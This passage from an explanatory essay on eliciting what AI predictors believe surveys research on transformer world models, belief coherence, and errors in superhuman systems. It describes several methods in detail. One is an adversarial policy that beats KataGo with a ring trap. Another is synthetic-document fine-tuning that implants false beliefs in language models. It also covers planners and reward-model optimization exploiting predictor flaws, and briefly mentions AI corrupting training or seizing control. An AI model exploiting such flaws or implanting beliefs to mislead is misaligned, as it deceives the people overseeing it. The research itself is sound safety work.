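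Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until they are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. They added two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, so a model that tracks the taxi's location should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the taxi is in two different situations, and the model should allow continuations in one that it rules out in the other. The models trained on shortest routes did badly on both tests.

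Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes that the random-walk model generated. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, but it still had to add streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the map looked much more like Manhattan. Detours also reduced the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model. It fell from 99 to 66 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, and to 6 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent.

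This evidence that the models had no coherent map seems strong, but it comes entirely from their output. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activations and found that the random-walk model does have an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also found that the model uses this map. When they changed the taxi's represented position to one near its destination, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from there.

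The model's errors come mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It represents about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, where they overlap and interfere. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in training. The signal for another intersection can then become stronger than the correct one, and the model may make a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of generated rides with only legal turns rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The model's errors aren't random, which may also explain why comparing them with random errors was misleading.

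The models trained on shortest routes are different. The table shows Vafa and colleagues' behavioral scores, where 1 is perfect, and how many intersections Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify from the activations.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Intersections identified reliably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
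| Shortest paths with variations | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues had trained a probe that identified the current intersection in 91 per cent of examples for the shortest-path model, which seems to conflict with the 12.7 per cent. The methods differ, but the gap may also arise because the probe's score counts busy intersections many times, while Beckmann and colleagues count each intersection once. A high average can therefore hide many intersections that the model doesn't represent clearly.

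An honest reporter for the random-walk model could usually say where the taxi was, even when the model was about to make an illegal turn. The shortest-path model plans routes extremely well, but a question about a quiet side street might have no clear answer in it. So a model's behavior alone doesn't prove whether it holds a belief.

### Orbits without gravity

Astronomers could predict planetary orbits before they could explain them. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer would also go from predicting orbits to learning the law behind them. They trained one on planet positions in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen.

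They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the gravitational force on a planet at each point. A model that already represented something like Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to learn this, but it predicted the force vectors poorly. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions, the ones they found bore no resemblance to Newton's law and differed between samples of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it relies on piecemeal heuristics. Their test measures what the model learns easily from new data, so it doesn't strictly rule out a representation of force that the model fails to use.

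Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which symbols stood for neighboring positions. It learned this only roughly, and a model needs accurate distances to calculate a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues found that the model represented the points on a circular orbit as four blurred clusters.

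Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers continuous coordinates and added noise to the training data to make predictions more stable. A transformer given a long record of past positions learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, as in Newton's theory. A developer's choice of input can determine whether a model has a belief about force to elicit.

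The model that fits ellipses is a good test of what "honest" should mean when a variable is missing, because it has no variable for force. A reporter could answer that the model has no view. With enough mathematics, it could also derive the correct force from the shape and timing of the orbit, which the model does represent. A direct translator should arguably do this, since it reports what the world model implies. But the more the reporter has to derive, the more the answer depends on its own knowledge of physics rather than the predictor's.

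Vafa and colleagues also found that transformers trained on the board game Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. If asked which player held a particular square, an honest reporter for such a model might be able to say only which moves were legal. A model with this tendency can still make finer distinctions, though. The taxi model represents intersections with the same legal turns similarly, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell individual intersections apart in its representations.

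### Coherent answers from capable models

Some older language models gave contradictory answers even to simple puzzles. Vafa and colleagues gave several models clues about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on compression, which measures this kind of consistency.

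The best recent models appear much more consistent, at least on some kinds of question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result. For each case, they asked for 16 responses, including a numerical probability, verbal judgments of likelihood and decisions.

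The decisions tested whether a model acted on a stable belief. Suppose it assigns a patient a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease. It should recommend screening if the instructions set a threshold of 20 per cent. It should also accept a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, because it is worth taking at any probability above 20 per cent. The same threshold applies if missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

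Smolin and Wilder assumed that one hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They treated *z* as the model's degree of belief and related it to each yes-or-no decision by

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) = ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]. The value of α sets how readily the model says "yes" to that kind of question, and β, which must be positive, sets how sharply its decisions respond to its belief. They estimated *z* from some of the responses and used it to predict others. If the model's answers had nothing in common, this would fail.

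For the most capable models, a single hidden number predicted responses well. Given two cases in which a model had responded differently, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, using the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the improvement over chance that the researchers got from using all the other responses. Weaker models were less consistent, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way.

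This is good evidence against the idea that capable models never have anything like a settled belief, and it supports evaluations such as MASK that compare a model's statements with its beliefs. It applies less clearly to the vault. The questions had two possible answers and used concepts common in the models' training text, so missing variables or mismatched concepts had little chance to show up. The method also infers beliefs from what models say and choose, so it doesn't show where a reporter could find those beliefs in the activations.

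Some beliefs also form only while a model is reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning came before. A reporter may therefore find no firm belief if it reads a model before the reasoning, and may find a belief specific to that run if it reads the model afterwards.

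Coherence is also not evidence of accuracy, because the method fits *z* to the model's responses without using the correct answers. A model that reversed every response of a coherent one would report 90 per cent where the other reported 10, and would accept every bet that the other declined. 1 − *z* would fit the reversed responses exactly as well as *z* fitted the originals, so the two models would be equally coherent. But if the original model were usually right, the reversed one would usually be wrong.

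A predictor fooled by a glass copy could be just as consistent. It could give a 97 per cent probability that the diamond is safe, bet accordingly, and advise against hiring a jeweler.

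## Do capable systems hold confident false beliefs?

The views described so far first disagree about how often a capable system will be sincerely wrong. An overseer can treat a strong system's honest answers as true if serious errors disappear as systems improve, but even a perfect reporter will repeat any errors that remain. The theorem about capable agents doesn't settle this, because it doesn't show whether any real system meets its conditions. The best evidence comes from systems that are very good at something and whose answers people can check.

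### A ring of stones

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. For each position, its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The network was trained to make this estimate from the results of games, so the training didn't depend on fallible human labels.

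In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go AI KataGo. This attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but couldn't see the network's weights. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and retrained the attacker, which then found a better strategy.

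In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker leaves a small group for KataGo to enclose with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from the outside. A novice can easily learn to save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late. The attacker captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

KataGo plays better the more it searches. At 4,096 search steps per move, where Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving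 the bot nine free stones, a handicap that would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. A direct translator, which honestly reports what the model believes, would have wrongly told the user that KataGo was almost certain to win. A user who knew the trick could have seen the danger on the board, so a reporter that simulated this user would have given the correct answer.

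The win estimate is a slightly awkward example of a false belief because KataGo's network learned to predict the results of games against itself. Another copy of KataGo might also have overlooked the ring, so 99 per cent could be a reasonable forecast for that game, though it may not be an answer to the user's question. But the user could ask directly whether the ring was safe. The network also predicts which player will own each point on the board, so a reporter would have relevant information to read, and the honest answer would presumably still have been "yes".

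Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. This difference could mean that KataGo knew about the danger, but it could equally be part of the mistake, for instance if the network treats a closed ring as especially safe. A reporter that turned this signal into a warning would be right about the board, but it might be wrong about what KataGo believed.

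KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a later network that used only 32 search steps, but it started winning again after it was trained further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer networks and built their own defense by training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds.

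| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Games won by a ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practised on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practised on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Newer attacks added to practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

The defenses helped, since later attackers won less often despite training specifically against these networks, but none removed the weakness. Another attacker beat the nine-round network in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues also trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same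 blind spot never exploits it.

The networks had trained on many rings but still lost when the shape was slightly different, so they seem to have learned particular cases rather than the general idea. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and to analyze games since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them.

This is a clear case of a superhuman system being confidently wrong about something a novice can learn. It doesn't show that such errors are common, because the attacker played millions of moves to reach positions that KataGo would rarely meet otherwise, and KataGo's estimates are excellent in normal games. It also doesn't contradict the theorem about capable agents, since KataGo does very badly when its opponent changes in this way.

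### Record-breaking weather

Weather is a better test of how a learned predictor handles unfamiliar inputs, because nobody searches for weather that will fool a forecast. Physics-based models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn from decades of past weather and now often produce better forecasts on average than physics-based models.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested AI models on events after 2017 that went above the highest or below the lowest value for the same location and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The journal version, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), counts 162,751 heat records in 2020, many of them from the same heatwave at neighboring points on the map.

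Most of the AI models beat the leading European physics-based model on ordinary temperatures, but the physics-based model was better on record-breaking ones at almost every forecast range. For those records, the AI models usually predicted too little heat, and their errors grew roughly in line with how far an event broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. They also tended to miss the same events, so a second AI model would have helped less than one might hope.

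This looked like strong evidence that learned predictors fail outside their experience. Two studies from October 2026 make it much weaker.

A single-number forecast may not show what probabilities a model has learned. Suppose the local record high is 40 degrees, and tomorrow's high has a 70 per cent chance of being 38 and a 30 per cent chance of being 42. Developers commonly train AI weather models to minimize the average squared error, which rewards forecasting the mean. A model that had learned these probabilities perfectly would therefore forecast 39.2 degrees. If the temperature reached 42, a tester would count a missed record, although the forecast was consistent with a 30 per cent chance of one. A physics-based model instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes forecast 42.

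Testing models only on days when a record occurred also favors those that forecast records too often. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both missed records and false alarms in forecasts for 2022. Three AI models missed 70 to 82 per cent of heat records, while the physics-based model missed 47 per cent. But 65 per cent of the heat records that the physics-based model forecast never happened, compared with 29 to 50 per cent for the AI models. Which model scored best depended on how heavily the score penalized false alarms. Biegert and colleagues found that the models' forecasts contained about the same amount of information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration. An earlier analysis, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), corrected the forecasts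 for such biases before comparing them and found that the AI models' forecasts were the most informative in most settings.

A fairer test compares systems that express uncertainty by producing many forecasts for the same day. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, did this for temperatures over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based set. For the two AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the figure was between 9 and 21 per cent. The AI systems' probabilities were also more reliable. About 97 records occurred for every 100 implied by WeatherNext 2's probabilities, compared with 148 for every 100 implied by the physics-based set.

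So the physics-based system was the overconfident one on record heat. Meteorologists usually correct its raw forecasts statistically before issuing them, and a simple correction removed most of the gap in missed records, though not in overall scores. The result covers one year and one variable, and its size depends on which measurements are treated as the truth. One standard dataset contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and another contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used the second dataset, the AI systems' advantage became inconsistent, but it returned when they used weather station readings.

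Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out limits on extrapolation. A record temperature for London may be ordinary on a summer day in Madrid, and the training data include both cities. Forecasting mistakes also become apparent within days, so developers can see where a model is overconfident and correct it. The newer studies do show that a learned predictor can go beyond its local training data without becoming confidently wrong, and that a tester can easily mistake a summary of uncertain beliefs for a false belief.

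### False facts implanted on purpose

In both cases so far, saying what the system believed takes some interpretation. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by choosing a false belief and training it into a language model. A developer might do this for safety, for example to give a model wrong information about how to make a weapon.

The main method is synthetic document fine-tuning. The researchers describe a world in which, say, people bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. A language model turns this description into thousands of varied documents written as if it were true, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The researchers train the target model on those documents much as its developers trained it on ordinary text.

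Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 such documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time, in Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Some were recent events that could easily have happened, and some were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Others were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For comparison, they tried telling the model the false fact in its instructions and directly editing its weights.

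They tested how deep the beliefs went in three ways:

- **Generality.** They gave the model tasks where the fact mattered but didn't come up directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the belief over four turns.
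- **Internal representation.** They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts.

Apart from the egregious facts, the implanted beliefs mostly passed the tests. The models used them in practical tasks, kept them under challenge, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model that it was the one mistaken. More reasoning barely helped. Qwen3-32B, for example, recalled that 350 degrees was the common advice but still settled on 450. Beliefs that came only from instructions also spread to related tasks, but they often collapsed under pressure. Direct editing worked badly throughout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a hybrid that trains a model to adopt whatever facts its prompt lists. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary instructions but still gave way in a long argument.

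The probes usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. A probe for belief should do this if the model really believes the falsehood. A baker who relied on the probe would then learn what the model believed, but would burn the cake because that belief is false.

In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to pick out the false ones. They trained each probe on all but one of the topics and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three out of five dated before then.

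A probe that flags a false statement doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. An overseer with a real model would also lack the labels needed to train such a probe.

The egregious facts were hard to implant, probably because they conflict with so much else the model has learned, but the training had some effect. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text. Like the models in the taxi and orbit experiments, it seems to have had no single settled belief.

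If models resist false beliefs that conflict with their other knowledge, greater capability should help with errors that have many consequences. It should help much less with an isolated fact, such as whether somebody swapped a diamond last Tuesday. Slocum and colleagues found no sign that size alone helps, since the false beliefs were at least as deep in larger models. These experiments show that a false belief can behave like a true one in every test the researchers tried, but not how often ordinary training produces such a belief. Few falsehoods have 40,000 consistent documents supporting them, although a mistake that everybody makes might.

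### Wrong answers that may be guesses

The obvious way to estimate how often capable systems hold confident false beliefs is to count their wrong answers to factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* asks difficult questions from economically important fields and allows models to decline to answer. Its main index counts each correct answer as plus one, each wrong answer as minus one and each refusal as zero, then multiplies the average by 100. The percentage of wrong answers is therefore the percentage of correct answers minus the index.

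In autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and an index of 46, so it must have answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up roughly seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right, and it declined or only partly answered the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, but its accuracy was no higher than the 66 per cent scored by the third most accurate entry. It was therefore wrong on at most about 12 per cent of the questions, and on at most about a third of those it didn't get right.

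These two models may differ more in when they guess than in what they believe. A model that is right with probability *p* gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, which is more than it gets for declining whenever *p* is above one half. A perfectly calibrated model that tries to maximize the index will therefore answer when it is only 51 per cent sure, and will be wrong on nearly half of those questions. If a developer rewards accuracy alone, the model does best by answering every question, however unsure it is. None of these wrong answers has to come from a confident false belief, and many would be honest best guesses.

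The rates also depend heavily on the questions and the scoring. Fortune (2026) found that on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company changed the model's reported hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 per cent. It also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give its best estimate of performance.

Asking the same question many times separates some guesses from beliefs, because a model inventing a date will often invent a different one next time. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures whether models get easy questions right every time, and the best score was 92.4 per cent (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). An occasional slip on a question the model normally gets right isn't a false belief either. Repetition can also mislead, since a model may give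 the same best guess every time with little confidence in it. To call a wrong answer a confident belief, one would want the model to repeat it, assign it a high probability, and act on it when something is at stake.

### Rising averages

Defenders of the capability view can fairly reply that models are quickly getting better at all of this. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, even the best models had an index only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. By autumn 2026, the best index it listed had risen from 33 earlier that year to 54, and the best accuracy from 57 to 68 per cent. Gubailovsky, in the Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first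 described them, and the newest models almost never cite papers that don't exist.

That progress makes it implausible that today's error rates will last. But developers could only set out to correct each of those weaknesses after somebody noticed it. Three of the weaknesses also grew worse, including the tendency to agree with the user, which people may reward without realizing it. KataGo had also improved for years without learning to recognize the ring.

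A rising average, like low average regret, can hide confident errors that cluster on one kind of question. If the errors are scattered at random, an overseer can plan for them, much as an insurer plans for fires.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure confident errors separately from guesses and track them across several generations of models. They would need questions whose answers became known only after training, or that testers set up themselves, and they would count only the answers that a model repeated, defended under challenge and acted on. If the capability view is right, false answers among these will become very rare on all kinds of questions. If they become rare only on questions where training penalized mistakes, then progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about the vault.

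The amount of computation needed to find such errors would be just as informative. Wang and colleagues needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate after KataGo had practised on rings, and they think much more practice could plausibly make the attack require too much computation to be practical. If the computation needed rises steeply as systems become more capable, their remaining false beliefs may be too rare to matter much outside an attack. But if an attacker can still find one with a few per cent of the computation used to train the system, as Tseng and colleagues' attacker did against the nine-round network, then serious errors remain easy to find despite the system's high capability.

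## Does choosing among plans select for the model's mistakes?

KataGo's blind spot did little harm until somebody trained an attacker to look for it. The SmartVault's own planner can find the predictor's mistakes without an attacker, because it searches for plans that score well, and a plan can score well either because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. The predictor may therefore be wrong far more often about the plans the vault carries out than about plans in general.

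### One plan in three

Suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans, and only 100 of them would keep the diamond safe. The predictor passes 99 per cent of the safe plans and 0.5 per cent of the 9,900 unsafe ones. On average it rejects one safe plan and passes 49.5 unsafe ones, so it is wrong about roughly 0.5 per cent of all plans. But the unsafe plans make up a third of the 148.5 it passes, and an honest reporter answers "safe" for those too.

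The result depends heavily on how rare safe plans are. If half of the 10,000 plans were safe, about 0.5 per cent of those that passed would be unsafe. If ten were safe, five in six of those that passed would be unsafe. With 100 safe plans, the predictor would have to pass unsafe plans about one-fiftieth as often to bring the unsafe share down to 1 per cent.

The predictor and an honest reporter are still very useful here. A plan picked at random has a 1 per cent chance of being safe, and a plan that passes has a 67 per cent chance. But an owner who knew only that the predictor was right 99.5 per cent of the time would expect much better odds.

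### The optimizer's curse

Planners usually rate plans on a scale rather than passing or failing them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. This is because the top option is likely to be one that was overestimated.

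In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With the same errors, the top rating among 1,000 equally good plans exceeds the plan's true value by about 3.2 on average, and among a million plans by about 4.9. The effect is smaller when the options differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their figures confirms.

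Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. For example, if the plans' true values vary as much as the predictor's errors and both are normally distributed, the owner should believe only half of a plan's apparent advantage over the average plan. This adjustment requires a good idea of how large the errors are, which is hard to get for facts that nobody can check.

Errors of this kind lead to disappointment but not necessarily to a bad choice. If they are equally large for every plan, the top-rated plan is still the best bet. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is a bad plan that the predictor mistakenly rates above every good one. A planner that tries ten plans has a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan and so choosing a bad one. The chance rises to 63 per cent if it tries 1,000 plans, and to over 99 per cent if it tries 5,000.

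### Searches that found the flaws

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave a well-known early demonstration. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, using 10,000 games played at random. Then they trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With the imitation's randomness turned down low, the agent survived for 2,086 time steps on average inside it, but for only 193 in the real game. An agent that moved at random survived for 210. (At that setting the monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it could benefit from the flaw without having to find it.)

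Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such damage grows. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer and whose scores developers use to improve language models. Since human judgments are expensive, a large reward model stood in for the humans, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. Gao and colleagues then used a small model's scores to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. The large model's scores first rose and then fell, following the curve

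R(d) = d(α − βd),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the language model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called KL divergence). The true gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance.

Random noise in the small reward model's scores would explain why the gain was smaller than those scores suggested, but ordinary noise wouldn't make the gain fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep favoring longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

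Current planners can still fail this way. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) tested published world models that predict a compressed description of future images. A planner searches for actions whose predicted result most resembles a picture of the goal. In each round it tries 300 action sequences, then focuses the next round on sequences similar to the best 30. On a task that requires going through a door to reach a goal, the plan's success rate peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds. It fell to 39 per cent after 30 rounds and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

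The cause was an inconsistency in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The world model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The search then found plans with oversized actions that exploited the inconsistency. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the share of problems lost fell from 52 to 5 per cent.

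The model's own forecasts gave almost no warning of failure. In pairs of one failed and one successful plan, the predicted cost identified the failed plan 51 per cent of the time, and the best of several tests for unfamiliar predictions did so 56 per cent of the time. A reporter that accurately relayed the forecast would have told the user that the failing plan would reach the goal.

Longer searches don't always select for the model's mistakes. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planning method. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, but the other six lost at most 8 per cent.

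*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent can vary its behavior continuously, a model that doesn't rank all the agent's possible policies correctly, or rate them all the same, must rank at least one worse policy above a better one. Such a model can't err only by treating some unequal policies as equal. This holds even among policies that are close to the best. The theorem doesn't show that a planner will find such a pair, or that the difference will be large enough to matter.

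### Tampering that the predictor knows about

A search can also exploit the model that imitates people's judgments, for instance by finding a plan that puts a photograph over the camera lens. If the predictor represents the theft that the photograph hides, it has made no mistake, and an honest answer will reveal the theft.

If the predictor itself wrongly expects the diamond to stay in place, the honest answer is "safe" and the plan goes ahead.

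The two kinds of failure can occur in the same search. Suppose that 300 of the unsafe plans that the predictor recognizes would look fine on camera. An owner who relied on the pictures would choose among these 300, the 99 safe plans and the 49.5 unsafe plans that the predictor wrongly judges safe, so only 22 per cent of the options would be safe. An honest reporter would let the owner rule out the 300, which raises the safe share to 67 per cent, but all the unsafe plans that remain would be ones the predictor is wrong about.

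### Learning from executed plans

Once the vault has carried out a plan, its developers can retrain the predictor on what happened. This gives the predictor new data on the kind of plan the search favors. Christiano and colleagues expect that a predictor may need training on increasingly sophisticated plans, though they leave the complications aside.

Retraining can work well. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes an agent trained inside a learned simulator of a ten-hero battle game. When the agent's real performance collapsed, its rewards inside the simulator showed little sign of it. Using a simulator retrained on real play raised the agent's real win rate by 9.2 percentage points. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that retraining a reward model *k* times during reinforcement learning adds an amount proportional to log *k* to the final true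 score, so each doubling of *k* adds the same amount. Retraining doesn't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from noise.

But somebody has to carry out the bad plan first. In the 10,000-plan example, an owner who picks at random from the plans that pass has a one in three chance of losing the diamond on the first attempt. Tian and colleagues' agent could try again after a failure. With shorter searches, its first plan solved 54 per cent of the door problems, and letting it plan again from wherever it ended up raised this to 88 per cent. The owner may not be able to try again if the diamond has left the country.

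*Low stakes alignment* (2021), an earlier essay by Christiano, states this condition explicitly. Retraining is enough if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior over a long time matters. The damage that AI systems can do before the next retraining must be small compared with everything at stake, and they mustn't be able to corrupt the training process or seize control in the meantime.

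Retraining also fails if the plan has left a perfect fake on the pedestal, because the new footage confirms the predictor's mistake.

Developers can let some of the failures happen where they do no harm. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes repeatedly correcting the trajectories that a planner produces and training the world model on the corrected versions. This is a sensible precaution wherever a reliable simulator can supply the corrections, though it won't fix mistakes that the simulator shares with the world model.

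### Avoiding uncertain plans

A more cautious planner could give lower scores to plans whose outcomes the predictor is unsure about. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes one such planning method, MOReL, which treats any highly uncertain step as leading to a state that the agent can't leave. The cautious Bayesian bound discussed earlier is another version of the idea. Ha and Schmidhuber got a similar benefit by making their imitation game more random, so the agent couldn't depend on its tricks. At the best setting, the agent survived for 1,092 steps in the real game instead of 193. With even more randomness it did worse, because the imitation was too hard to learn from.

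Disagreement between several models is a common measure of uncertainty. Suppose the vault gets a second predictor with the same error rates and accepts only plans that both predictors approve. If their mistakes are independent, the number of unsafe plans accepted falls from 49.5 to about 0.25, while 98 safe plans remain, so about one accepted plan in 400 is unsafe. But if half of the unsafe plans that fool the first predictor also fool the second, one in five accepted plans is still unsafe.

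Models trained on the same data are likely to share mistakes. On the door task, Tian and colleagues penalized plans on which five versions of the world model disagreed. This raised the success rate from 39 to 61 per cent, compared with the 82 per cent they got by correcting the position data.

A consistency check worked better. A small network estimated the total movement needed to get from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalized plans whose actions didn't match these estimates. This raised success to 76 per cent without retraining the world model, because the oversized actions didn't fit the model's own forecast. The check brought no significant gain to the planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and it lowered some of their success rates. It would also miss an error that is consistent with everything else the model predicts, as mistaking a glass copy for a diamond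 might be.

### Searching less

If long searches find the predictor's mistakes, the planner could stop sooner. On the door task, stopping after 11 rounds would have kept the success rate at 56 per cent. But Tian and colleagues knew when to stop by running the plans and seeing which ones worked. They couldn't have known from the model's forecasts, which kept improving.

For reward models, there is now a rule of thumb. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the true gain can't exceed

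σ √( 2 min{ *K*, log(1 + 2*pM*) } ),

where *K* limits the KL divergence from the original model, *M* is the number of human comparisons, *p* is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question, and σ is how much the answers vary in true quality. Once *K* passes roughly log(*pM*), more optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. Where data is the limiting factor, doubling the possible gain takes about a trillion relevant comparisons instead of a thousand.

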